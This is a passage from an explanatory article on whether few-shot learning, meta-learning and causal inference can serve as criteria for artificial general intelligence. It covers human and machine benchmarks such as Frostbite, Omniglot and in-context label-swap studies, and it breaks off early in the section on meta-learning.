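# Few-shot learning, meta-learning and causal inference as criteria for artificial general intelligence

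## What the three criteria are and who proposed them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for it, so researchers have tried to name the abilities it would need. Three come up repeatedly. Few-shot learning is learning a new task from a handful of examples. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is learning across many tasks in a way that makes later tasks quicker to learn. Causal inference is working out what would happen under an action, or what would have happened under a different one. All three concern how a system copes with something new, so a machine could know a great deal and still be poor at them.

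### What people mean by AGI

The idea rests on an old distinction between narrow AI, which does a specific task well, and general AI, which would have a person's flexibility. *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, which a panel of researchers wrote in 2021 for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), draws this distinction and gives AlphaGo as an example of narrow AI. AlphaGo is the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five in 2016. The panel observed that DeepMind's training method had wide application, but the program itself could only play Go.

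In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) trace the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that could take the place of human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's description of AGI already included the ability to learn to solve problems that the system knew nothing about when it was built.

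Some current definitions of AGI compare the machine with a human mind. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), for example, requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Other definitions compare the machine with a workforce. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "economically valuable work", as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes, and expert surveys often ask about machines that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026). Definitions based on economic output set no explicit condition on learning, such as a limit on how many examples the machine may need.

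In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI had arrived, pointing to the model GPT-6 Astra. Neither defined AGI or gave a threshold for it, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

### Some terms from machine learning

A task is a job with a way to tell good answers from bad ones, such as naming the letter in a picture or scoring points in a game. An example is one solved instance of the task, such as a picture paired with the right letter. In few-shot learning, researchers call each example a "shot".

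Most current systems are neural networks, large collections of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. During training, a program runs the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the answers improve a little each time. Developers can later fine-tune the network by briefly training it further for a particular job.

In-context learning means that a trained model does a new task from examples or experience in its input, without any change to its weights. For example, a user types three dates, each followed by the same date in an unusual format, then adds a fourth date, and a trained language model converts the fourth in the same way. The model loses what it picked up when the input is removed, unless other software stores that information and supplies it again. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only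 during training and in context. They think a robust system should also acquire and retain skills over time. This is usually called continual learning, in which a system builds on what it has learned over a long period without losing earlier skills.

### A person with an unfamiliar gadget

Suppose a woman watches a friend make two cups of tea with a kitchen gadget she has never seen, which has a dial and a button. She then makes a third cup herself, at a dial setting the friend never used. This is few-shot learning, and the two demonstrations are the "shots". Many rules fit two demonstrations, including the rule that the gadget works only on that day of the week. She can learn from so few because she already expects that dials set amounts, buttons start things, and the day doesn't matter. What a learner assumes before seeing the examples of a new task is called its prior.

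Her expectations came from using dozens of earlier appliances. She learned facts about those appliances, and also how to approach a new one by changing one control at a time, trying to hold the button down, and looking for a reset. If the tenth gadget takes her five minutes and the first took an hour, she has become better at learning itself, which is meta-learning. Seeing this improvement requires a series of gadgets, because mastering one quickly doesn't show whether she is getting better as a learner or was always this quick.

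The lamp glows whenever the water is hot. By watching, she cannot tell whether the lamp heats the water, the hot water lights the lamp, or a hidden switch does both. Such a switch would be a confounder, a common cause that makes two things move together although neither causes the other. She removes the lamp, presses the button, and still gets hot water. This is an intervention, because she set the lamp's state from outside instead of observing it, and it shows that the lamp was not heating the water. The next day the gadget boils over, and she wonders whether it would have done so at a lower setting. She cannot rerun that morning, so she has to answer this counterfactual question using some idea of how the gadget works.

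### The proposal of Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, the best-known text to bring these ideas together, Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman asked what human learners have that the neural networks of the time lacked. They released the paper as a preprint in 2016 and published it in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2017.

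One of their two test cases was learning to recognise and draw new handwritten characters. The other was Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player hops between drifting ice floes to build an igloo before time runs out. DeepMind's Deep Q-Network (DQN), a network that learned games from the pixels on the screen and the score, had reached human level or better on 29 of 49 Atari games, but not on Frostbite. After the equivalent of 924 hours of play, it scored less than 10% of what a professional gamer scored after about two hours of practice. Improved versions later reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score, but they still learned slowly. One of them had reached only 46% after 231 hours, and after two hours it was barely above random play. Two of the authors each watched about two minutes of expert play and then beat the professional's average within 20 minutes of practice.

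Two people playing informally is weak evidence, but the gap between them and the DQN is so wide that its exact size hardly matters. The DQN lacked sample efficiency, the ability to reach a given level of skill with little experience. "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" treats flexibility as just as important. A person who can play Frostbite can immediately try for the lowest possible score, or aim to beat a friend by only a little, whereas the DQN would have needed retraining for each new goal.

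A reviewer objected to this comparison because the human player has years of experience with games, objects and other people, while the DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said that this was their point. People never start from scratch, so a machine that learns like them needs a way to apply rich prior knowledge to a new task. The objection still limits what the Frostbite figures show, because they count only experience of that one game and leave out everything the player learned before it.

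What should the machine bring? The paper proposes several ingredients. Two of them appear in infancy: an intuitive physics (objects persist and do not pass through one another) and an intuitive psychology (other people have goals and beliefs). Another set concerns speed, that is, how people put rich mental models to use in real time. Three more concern learning:

- Compositionality is building new ideas out of known parts, as when someone sees a strange two-wheeled vehicle for the first time and understands it as wheels, a platform and handlebars.
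- Causality, in this paper, means having a model of the process behind the data. A model counts as causal if its steps resemble, at an abstract level, how the data really came about, so that a causal model of a letter describes pen strokes and not just patterns of ink.
- Learning-to-learn, a phrase the authors take from the psychologist Harry Harlow's work of 1949, means that practice on related tasks speeds up the next one.

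This notion of causality is looser than the one in the gadget story because it does not define a cause by what happens when somebody intervenes. The authors still expect causal models to predict the effects of interventions. For example, someone who can simulate a tower of blocks in her head can say what would happen if a block were removed or made of lead.

Learning from few examples is missing from the list because the list is meant to explain it. In this account, causal models, compositionality and learning-to-learn produce rapid learning from little data. The three criteria therefore mix an outcome (few-shot learning) with two of its proposed sources (meta-learning and causal inference), which is one reason to doubt that they are independent of each other.

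"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" calls learning-to-learn a powerful ingredient, but warns that training ordinary networks on many related tasks might not be enough to make them generalise as people do. In one example, a network trained on 13 Atari games still needed one or two million frames of a new game to reach scores that otherwise took four or five million. By the paper's informal estimate, people reached those scores in a few minutes. The paper argues that practice on many tasks could help more if the learner represented each task in terms of its parts and causes. In 2016 this was a conjecture about networks much smaller than today's. The paper also mentions the hope that enough data, tasks and computing power would suffice, but is uncertain whether that is realistic.

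The paper proposes ingredients for machines modelled on human cognition, not a test for AGI. According to the authors, it has little bearing on AI research that does not use that model, and their ingredients are not the only ones. A system that lacked them all would not be human-like in their sense, but they leave open whether it could still be general.

### How the ideas became attached to general AI

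Other writers made that connection, mostly for one ability at a time. The computer scientist Judea Pearl made it for causality. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning* (2018), he argued that systems working purely from statistical association cannot reason about interventions or about what might have been, and so cannot be the basis of "strong AI", an older name for human-level machine intelligence. *AI-GAs* (2019) made the connection for meta-learning. It proposed building an algorithm that produces general AI instead of assembling general AI by hand. Two of the plan's three pillars are learning the architecture of networks and learning the learning rule itself.

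Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, combined fast adaptation, learning to learn and causal structure in one research programme, as parts of a method for building a better learner. In his Turing Award lecture of September 2019, *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, 2019), he described machine learning as still far from human-level AI, partly because trained networks relied on superficial clues and did badly once conditions changed. His remedy assumes that when the world changes, usually only one or a few of its mechanisms change. When a person closes her eyes, for example, many pixels in an image of her change, but only one fact about her does. A learner that has the right causal variables should therefore have little to relearn after a change, and should adapt quickly. Bengio proposed using the speed of adaptation to identify causal structure. An inner loop does the ordinary learning,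 while an outer loop adjusts the learner's assumptions about what causes what, favouring those that make adaptation fastest.

Huimin Peng's two 2021 preprints sometimes resemble the three criteria more in wording than in substance. *A Brief Survey of Associations Between Meta-Learning and General AI* covers meta-learning at length and mentions its use on few-shot tasks, but the demand that general AI account for causality comes from another author, whose work Peng is summarising. *User-Oriented Smart General AI System Under Causal Inference* sketches a system with one channel for meta-learning and one for causal inference. The causal channel estimates which characteristics of the people who build models affect the results. It uses these estimates to advise them, and might tell a statistician to take more computer science courses, but it does not test whether the machine understands causes.

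In 2021, the AI100 panel counted learning from a small number of examples and continual learning among the signs of progress towards general AI, and it credited much of the progress in continual learning to meta-learning methods. But it placed causality under common sense, along with analogy and a vast store of mostly unconscious knowledge about the world, and called common sense an important missing ingredient.

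No single text is the agreed source of exactly these three criteria. *Causal-Symbolic Meta-Learning (CSML)* (Zayaan S, 2025) combines all three in a system that learns a shared causal model across many tasks in order to handle new ones from a handful of examples, but it describes a technique rather than a set of criteria. The broader lists vary. Lake and colleagues include compositionality and intuitive physics, and the AI100 panel includes continual learning. *Prospective Learning* lists continual learning, built-in constraints, curiosity and causal estimation as the four factors of learning for an uncertain future. The three criteria are best taken as a common selection from a longer and unsettled list.

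### Three readings of "criterion"

A criterion for AGI can be a necessary condition, an ability that any AGI must have. Pearl claims that reasoning about interventions is necessary in this sense, so a single system that was plainly general but could not do it would refute his claim. Burnell and colleagues, who were at Google DeepMind when they wrote their paper, divide cognition into ten faculties and hold that a system lagging behind people in any one of them cannot match the generality of human intelligence. None of the three abilities is a separate faculty in their scheme. Learning is one of the ten, choosing a learning strategy comes under metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), and causal matters are split between memory and problem solving.

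Calling a criterion sufficient is a bolder claim, because it means that any system that meets it is AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to this claim. They score systems out of 100% on a battery of abilities adapted from human intelligence tests, and a score of 100% "signifies AGI". The battery covers ten domains, including reading and writing, memory, hearing and speed, so it requires much more than the three abilities. A system that had everything on the list and still failed at ordinary cognitive work would refute a claim of sufficiency. Burnell and colleagues are wary of making the claim even for their own ten faculties. They want further scrutiny of a system that scores in the 99th percentile on all ten, because no practical sample of people captures the full range of human ability.

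On the most modest reading, an ability is worth measuring because more of it should raise one's confidence that a system is general, though it doesn't settle the matter. The ARC Prize team, which runs a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, took this view in September 2026 when GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score in one of two test set-ups. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) reported that the team called the result important progress in generality but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. If a system met the test items or their solutions during training, a high score is weak evidence of how it would handle something new, so Burnell and colleagues want the tasks kept private.

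## Few-shot learning

To test few-shot learning, a tester shows a system a handful of solved examples of a new task and then scores it on fresh cases. The test is easy to set up, but the score is harder to interpret because it depends heavily on what the system already knew, and the leading systems of 2026 have trained on a large share of what people have put online.

### The N-way K-shot set-up

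Researchers usually describe few-shot classification as "N-way K-shot", meaning that the learner must sort items into N classes, given K labelled examples of each. These N × K examples form the support set, and the items to be classified form the query set. In a 5-way 1-shot task about birds, for instance, the support set holds one photograph of each of five species, and the query set holds other photographs of the same species. Researchers exclude these species from the earlier training so that the task is new to the learner.

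A few-shot accuracy score is hard to interpret without the number of classes (ways) and the number of labelled examples per class (shots). Random guessing gets 20% right in a 5-way task and 5% in a 20-way task, and more shots usually improve accuracy. The choice of classes also matters, because five kinds of gull are much harder to tell apart than a gull, an owl, a duck, a heron and a penguin.

In zero-shot learning (K = 0), the learner gets a description of the task, such as an instruction to sort film reviews into positive and negative ones, but no solved examples. Transfer learning is a wider term for using what a system learned on one task to do better on another, whatever the number of examples. Fine-tuning is one way to do this and can use five examples or five million. "Few-shot" refers only to the amount of data about the new task, so a language model that reads three examples in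 its prompt and an image classifier that a developer fine-tunes on three photographs are both doing few-shot learning.

### Why a few examples can be enough

Suppose a computer program accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the others. A learner finds out that the program accepts 16, 8, 2 and 64. Does it also accept 32?

The examples do not logically determine whether 32 is in the set, because each of the other 96 numbers could be in or out. That leaves 2<sup>96</sup> sets that fit the examples, and exactly half of them contain 32. A learner that treated all these sets as equally likely would give 32 a 50% chance, and it would give 10, 87 and every other unseen number the same chance. More examples wouldn't help, since the learner would find out only about the numbers it was shown. To generalise, the learner needs a prior that favours some sets over others before it sees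 any examples.

The puzzle comes from Joshua Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*. Tenenbaum asked eight people to rate how likely other numbers were to belong to the same set as the examples they were shown. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, but rated 8 slightly higher than 9 and 17 slightly higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the powers of two close to certain and everything else close to zero. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, they accepted nearby numbers, and their ratings dropped below 50% about two or three steps outside the range of the examples.

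Tenenbaum explained all three patterns with Bayes' rule. To update the odds between two hypotheses, the rule multiplies them by the ratio of the evidence's probability under the first hypothesis to its probability under the second. Up to 100, there are 6 powers of two and 50 even numbers. If the examples are drawn at random from the accepted numbers, each had a 1/6 chance of being drawn under "powers of two" and a 1/50 chance under "even numbers". Each example therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "powers of two" by 50/6, or about 8.3.

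Suppose, for illustration, that the learner initially considers "even numbers" 20 times as likely as "powers of two". After *n* examples, the odds for "powers of two" are (1/20) × (50/6)<sup>*n*</sup> to 1. If one of these two rules is right, the program accepts 10 only if the rule is "even numbers", which gives the last column below.

| Examples seen | Odds for "powers of two" | Chance that the program accepts 10 |
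|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.4 to 1 | 71% |
| 2 | 3.5 to 1 | 22% |
| 3 | 29 to 1 | 3% |
| 4 | 240 to 1 | 0.4% |

Four examples are enough to overturn a strong initial preference because the factors multiply. But set size can't be the whole explanation. The rule "powers of two except 4 and 32" covers only the four examples, and by the same arithmetic it makes them about five times more probable than "powers of two" does, since (6/4)<sup>4</sup> ≈ 5. People ignore this rule because it seems absurd to them from the start. Tenenbaum's model leaves out such patchwork sets and gives each of the simple mathematical rules the same prior, without the 20-to-1 handicap used here.

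The calculation also depends on where the examples come from. If somebody had picked four numbers in advance and the program had accepted all of them, both rules would fit equally well, and the odds would stay at 20 to 1 for "even numbers". A version of Tenenbaum's model that checks only whether a rule fits accounted for 74% of the variation in people's ratings, against 91% for the full model, and did not become more definite as examples accumulated. Eight people playing an artificial game are a small basis for a theory of learning, but Tenenbaum found much the same with made-up words. People who saw three Dalmatians labelled "blicket" soon narrowed the word to Dalmatians.

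A machine also needs a prior. A language model gets its prior mostly from pretraining, the long first stage of training on a huge body of text. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that learning from examples in the input can work only if the new task has something in common with the pretraining tasks.

### Omniglot

The best-known test of learning from a single example uses handwriting. The Omniglot dataset holds 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems, according to *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026), and records both the finished images and the pen strokes. Its creators took stock of it in a progress report, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum's *The Omniglot challenge* (2019). They had set five tasks, and wanted a single model to do all of them as well as people do:

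- recognise a new character after seeing it once, by finding it among 20 characters from the same alphabet;
- work out the strokes that make up a new character;
- draw fresh examples of a new character after seeing it once;
- invent characters that would fit into an unfamiliar alphabet;
- invent characters with no constraint.

Bayesian Program Learning (BPL) represents a handwritten character as a small program that draws it from strokes and smaller pen movements. Given one image, BPL searches for programs that could plausibly have produced it. To decide whether a second image shows the same character, it estimates how well the same programs, allowing for natural variation in handwriting, would explain that image. BPL learns from a separate "background" set of alphabets which pen movements are common and how much people vary them.

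In the drawing tasks, judges tried to tell BPL's drawings from people's, and guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The judges were right 52% of the time for new examples of a character, 49% for characters made to fit an alphabet and 51% for characters invented freely. They did best, at 59%, when judging the order and shape of the strokes.

The error rates for recognising a character after one example were as follows. "Enlarged" training adds more alphabets and treats existing characters turned on their side or upside down as new ones.

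| | Original task, 30 background alphabets | Original task, 5 background alphabets | Enlarged training, same alphabet | Enlarged training, different alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | at most 4.5% | | | |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% | | |
| Simple image network (2015) | 13.5% | 23.2% | | |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | | | 1.5% | 2.5% |

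A prototypical network turns each image into a list of numbers and assigns a new image to the class whose examples lie nearest. The attentive recurrent comparator alternates repeatedly between the two images it is comparing, and it was also trained on stretched and shifted copies of the images. The human error rate is an upper limit because the participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be careful.

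In 2019, Lake and colleagues complained that the field had made the test easier. Many researchers asked their networks to tell apart characters from different alphabets, which look less alike, and trained them on far more characters. The prototypical network had an error rate of 4.0% on that version, but 13.7% when Lake and colleagues retrained it on the original task. They consider the version with only five training alphabets closest to human experience, because most people know only one or a few alphabets. On that version, the network made about seven times as many errors as BPL. They also found that the other four tasks had received much less attention, and that no new model had attempted all five.

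The comparison favours BPL in that it learned from pen strokes as well as images, and its designers built in the assumption that a moving pen produces characters, while the networks learned only from images. This deliberate advantage illustrates the same point as the number game, that a learner with a strong and correct prior needs few examples and little background training. But people had to write this prior by hand, and it applies only to handwriting. The attentive recurrent comparator's 1.5% also shows that, with enough background data, a network without such a prior could beat the human figure on recognition.

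Recognition is still the Omniglot task that fits most easily into a machine-learning paper. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), researchers trained a network on artificial random data, then froze everything except its input and output layers and trained those on Omniglot. The network learned to sort the characters into five classes, although its inner layers had never trained on handwriting and its input was a numerical summary that another network had computed from each image. A general procedure for matching items and copying their labels is apparently enough for this task. Success at it is therefore weak evidence that a system understands how people write a letter, which the five Omniglot tasks together were supposed to test.

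### GPT-3 and examples in the prompt

Few-shot learning took on a more general meaning in 2020, when Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described the language model GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They used in-context learning, in which the examples are written into the model's input as ordinary text. The same model could then attempt translation, arithmetic, trivia questions and many other tasks, and on many of them it did better with examples than with an instruction alone. The gain from examples tended to grow with the size of the model. On some tasks, GPT-3 remained well behind models fine-tuned for those tasks.

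Omniglot's testers knew exactly which alphabets a model had trained on, but GPT-3 had trained on so much text that nobody could easily tell whether a task was new to it. Brown and colleagues themselves pointed out that the model might learn a task from the examples in its prompt, or might only use them to identify a task it had already learned during training.

### Learning a task or recognising it

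Researchers can test whether a model learns a task from the examples in its prompt by randomizing the examples' labels. If film reviews in the prompt are labelled "positive" or "negative" at random, a model that learns the task from them should fail. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) reports this test on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, where the models of the time lost surprisingly little accuracy. Apparently the models could already do tasks such as judging a review, and the examples helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format.

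A harsher version swaps the labels consistently, so that every good review is labelled "negative". In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues found that small models largely kept to the usual meanings of the words, while large ones could follow the swapped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) points out that the two experiments require different things of the model. When the labels are random, the model has to disregard them and give the ordinary answer, whereas when they are swapped, it has to follow a new rule that only the examples reveal. A model can therefore pass both by using what it already knows when the labels are random and following the examples when they are consistent.

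Random labels do destroy performance when a model has no other information about the task. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that small networks that learned an artificial task from scratch were 78.3% accurate with proper labels and 49.6% accurate, no better than chance, with shuffled ones. Min and colleagues' result thus depends on the task being familiar, and doesn't show that networks in general ignore the link between an example and its label.

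More recent work on swapped labels has produced mixed results, at least for smaller models. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that small language models cannot swap their labels at all, partly because a measure of "override" was exactly zero. This measure counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which is impossible with two opposite labels, so it is zero by definition. The more informative figure is that about 52% of the answers followed the swapped labels, which suggests that the models were influenced by both rules and had adopted neither. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, by contrast, even models with little more than a billion weights improved as they saw more swapped examples, on tasks that required understanding a given text. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*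 (2025) reports that a model learned swapped labels for financial news, but needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona.

These results are consistent with the arithmetic of the number game. A model trained on millions of uses of "positive" in its ordinary sense starts with very high odds against the swapped meaning, and a few examples may not be enough to overcome them.

A few examples can also shift a model's guesses without improving its understanding. *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) tested whether three fairly small models could identify phrases such as "take a walk", in which the verb carries little meaning of its own. Each model received one example and one counterexample. Llama 3.1 8B labelled too many phrases as this type, and Qwen 2.5 labelled too few. GPT-OSS-20B was more balanced and got 82%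 right. Accuracy alone can hide this kind of bias, particularly if the test has many more cases of one class than of the other.

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests that the ARC Prize team runs, extends the doubt about recognition into a general objection. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he argues that a language model collects millions of small text-processing programs while learning to predict text, and that a prompt retrieves one of them rather than teaching the model a new skill from examples. He cites early ChatGPT, which, when asked whether ten kilos of steel or one kilo of feathers is heavier, replied that they weigh the same. That is the right answer to the familiar riddle about one kilo of each.

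In the chapter, which dates from around 2025, Chollet writes that in 2024 systems began to search for solutions, or even adjust their weights, while working on a test problem. He saw in this the first signs of real adaptation. His objection therefore applies mainly to models that answer immediately from fixed knowledge, whereas the leading models now often reason at length before they answer.

Few-shot learning that works by recognizing a known task has a limit that follows from Bayes' rule. If a learner gives a task a prior probability of zero, no number of examples can raise it, because zero times anything is zero. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) applies this to language models. A model that can only choose among the tasks in its training could never choose a task that was missing from it. But an agent may be able to split a long, unfamiliar task into parts that it knows. This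 account of how a model could go beyond its training is theoretical, and experiments have to show how often models do so.

It also makes the machines more like Tenenbaum's players. The players had known about powers of two since school and needed four examples to pick the idea out, yet it is natural to say that they learned the program's rule. If recognising a familiar idea in a new place doesn't count as learning for a language model, it doesn't count for the players either. Chollet himself holds that people understand new things by recombining abstractions they already have. So the most useful tests combine familiar parts in new ways.

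### Invented languages and unfamiliar images

An invented language is one way to obtain such a combination. *Talking with Oompa Loompas* (2025) describes an experiment in which language-model agents had to converse with a bot that understood only Tinkatongue, a language made up for the purpose. The agents received feedback. They imitated the bot, babbled, and systematically tried combinations of words, but none managed a fully successful conversation within 100 responses. The models dated from September 2025 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence of how models from late 2026 would perform. Learning by trial and error in conversation is also harder than learning from a clean set of solved examples.

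Existing constructed languages are easier to study at scale but less certain to be new to a model. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collects sentences from 21 of them, including Esperanto. Models translated better when a language had borrowed its vocabulary from natural languages, which suggests that they relied on prior knowledge. The models also learned all eight languages that had enough parallel text, but they did so through further training on that text, which is a different ability from learning a language from a few sentences in the prompt.

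*CL-bench* (February 2026) is closer to everyday work. Experts wrote 500 long documents containing knowledge that models could not have seen in training, because the experts had invented it, altered known facts or chosen very specialised material. Models had to use these documents to solve 1,899 tasks, and the paper reports that the frontier models of the time struggled. Some of the documents contradict what a model learned in training, so they pose the swapped-label problem in a more realistic form. But the documents explain things at length, and a model could be good at following a long explanation while being poor at inferring a rule from three examples, or the reverse.

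*Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (Islam, 2026) is the most careful recent attempt to separate learning from recognition. Islam gave a coding agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 five labelled images for each of ten new classes, which were look-alikes such as different gulls and terns or different breeds of cat. The agent had to write a program that set the final weights of an existing object detector so that the detector would find and name the new classes, without fine-tuning it in the usual way.

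With five images per class, the agent beat fine-tuning by 11 points on birds and 12 on cats, on a 100-point accuracy score, and tied with it on cars and aircraft. The advantage disappeared with ten images per class. A simpler classifier that worked outside this part of the detector did better than both the agent and fine-tuning on every set.

To test whether the agent had learned from the images or already knew about classes such as gulls and cats, Islam hid the class names and pictures from it, shuffled the names, and regrouped real classes into invented ones. None of these changes had a detectable effect, but the experiment had only three runs per condition, and the margins of error were wide enough to hide a moderate effect. Satellite pictures of ships gave clearer evidence. A model working from the names alone could classify only 41% of the ships, against nearly 100% of the cars, so prior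 knowledge of the classes helped little. The agent still beat the average fine-tuning result by about 5 points when it could not see the names, and it did worse when it could. Its absolute score on ships was low, at roughly 12 out of 100 in the main runs.

This is decent evidence that the agent could use five examples without relying on knowledge of the particular classes. Like a person, though, it brought a lot of prior knowledge to the task. Nearly all its programs used the average of the examples in each class, a standard textbook technique in machine learning, and the detector had already learned to turn images into useful numbers by training on a huge number of pictures.

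### How much earlier experience should count

A system that learns each class from five images appears much less sample-efficient when its earlier training data is counted.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens, roughly word-sized pieces of text, between birth and adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human total and a hundred trillion is 500,000 times, and Patel describes the gap as close to a million-fold. Driving shows a similar gap. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that its writer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida, whereas Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on the road and billions more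 in simulation.

Samuel Knoche, in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, argues that most such comparisons are unfair. The teenager has already spent nearly two decades seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do, so those 50 hours are more like fine-tuning. He cites a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who redrew a simple video game to make its ladders, monsters and keys unrecognizable. People finished the original in under two minutes but needed more than 20 for the redrawn version. Most of these changes had little effect on a machine learner playing a smaller, related game, because it had no prior knowledge of such objects. The experiment shows how much people's speed depends on prior knowledge, but not whether they inherit that knowledge or acquire it in childhood.

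Knoche also thinks that counting words alone leaves out most of what a child takes in. By his estimate, the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits per second. Over the roughly 200 million seconds that a child is awake before the age of 12, this comes to 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits each, contains 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits. On this measure, the child has received about 15 times more data than the model.

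People who have been blind from birth, or even both deaf and blind, are just as intelligent as everyone else. Dwarkesh Patel raises this objection to the calculation, as does the AI researcher Steven Byrnes in a comment on Knoche's post. If a person can do without nearly all of that visual data, its quantity can't be what makes people quick learners. Byrnes adds that a fair count would also have to include the images that models train on.

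A second dispute concerns size. The human brain has 100 trillion or more connections, many more than current models have weights, and larger networks need less data to reach the same performance. Knoche considers this part of the explanation. Dwarkesh Patel replies with the formula that researchers fitted to the training of language models in the "Chinchilla" study of 2022:

error = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

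Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. In a model that makes the best use of its computing budget, the last two terms are about the same size. An infinitely large network would remove the term with *N*, so the term with *D* could roughly double without increasing the total error. With β at about 0.3, that term doubles when *D* shrinks by a factor of 2<sup>1/0.3</sup>, or about ten. A tenfold saving in data is far too small to close a gap of many thousandfold. The argument assumes that a formula fitted to ordinary language models still holds for networks of any size, and it applies only to that way of training them.

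Other methods need less data because they do more computation on each piece of it. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program that learns an internal model of a game and plans with it, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play, starting from scratch. The programs that Knoche compares still lost to people on nine of the games, including Frostbite. Many of the nine require long exploration with few rewards, and people have an advantage in them because they already recognise objects such as the igloo in Frostbite.

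Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares pretraining to the evolution of a species, which slowly compresses ancestral experience into DNA. It compares what a trained model does with its input to learning within one lifetime. On this view, trillions of training tokens count against a model no more than billions of years of natural selection count against a person, and the fair comparison gives both the same few examples.

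Dwarkesh Patel objects that the genome is too small to hold the equivalent of a trained model's weights. It has about three billion letters, which would fit into less than a gigabyte, and only 1–2% of it codes for proteins, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. He suggests that evolution may have found a good learning procedure and good goals for it, but that a person must learn the equivalent of the weights after birth. This counts against the idea that babies inherit a trained network, but has less force against the idea that they inherit a strong prior, because a prior can be compact. Tenenbaum's model of the number game, for instance, needs only a short list of rules and ranges to learn from four examples.

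Perhaps pretraining matches neither evolution nor a child's learning. The linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026) argue that the debate over what language models imply for theories of grammar has mixed up learning, maturation and evolution. Pretraining has something in common with all three. It gives a model general habits, as evolution does, but also facts such as the capital of Peru, which children have to learn.

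The practical disagreement is about what happens after pretraining. Dwarkesh Patel points out that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, whereas AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce training material for a single skill. Knoche notes that a model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its prompt. Both can be right because they describe different kinds of learning. A model can learn quickly from its prompt, but unlike a person, it doesn't retain what it learned once the prompt is gone. Lasting changes to its weights still take a lot of data.

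Byrnes proposes learning to drive as a test of the two sides. He says that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds, then practise for 30 hours in a real car, and drive as well as a person. Knoche agrees that some ideas are missing, but he thinks there is about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive at a human level from around two years of varied driving. That would be far less driving than Waymo has used, but still hundreds of times more than a teenager gets.

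## Meta-learning

A learner can learn from a few examples only if it starts with suitable expectations. Bayesian Program Learning got some of these from its designers, who built in the idea that characters are drawn by a moving pen, and learned others from its background alphabets. In meta-learning, a machine learns such expectations from many tasks, so that each later task takes less data or time.

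### The inner loop and the outer loop

Meta-learning puts one learning process inside another. The inner loop learns a single task, such as telling five species of bird apart from one photograph of each. The outer loop runs across many such tasks and changes how the inner loop learns. It might change the weights that the inner loop starts from, the rule for adjusting them, or what the learner keeps in memory. In general, the outer loop looks for the settings φ that minimise this quantity:

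the average, over many tasks, of the error on new cases of a task *after* learning from its examples with settings φ

A whole task therefore plays the part that a single example plays in ordinary training.

The word "after" distinguishes meta-learning from multi-task training, in which one network trains on many tasks and developers test it on those tasks without further learning. Transfer also differs from meta-learning, because it can happen without an outer loop. For example, a Spanish speaker finds Italian easier to learn even if nobody planned her Spanish lessons with Italian in mind.

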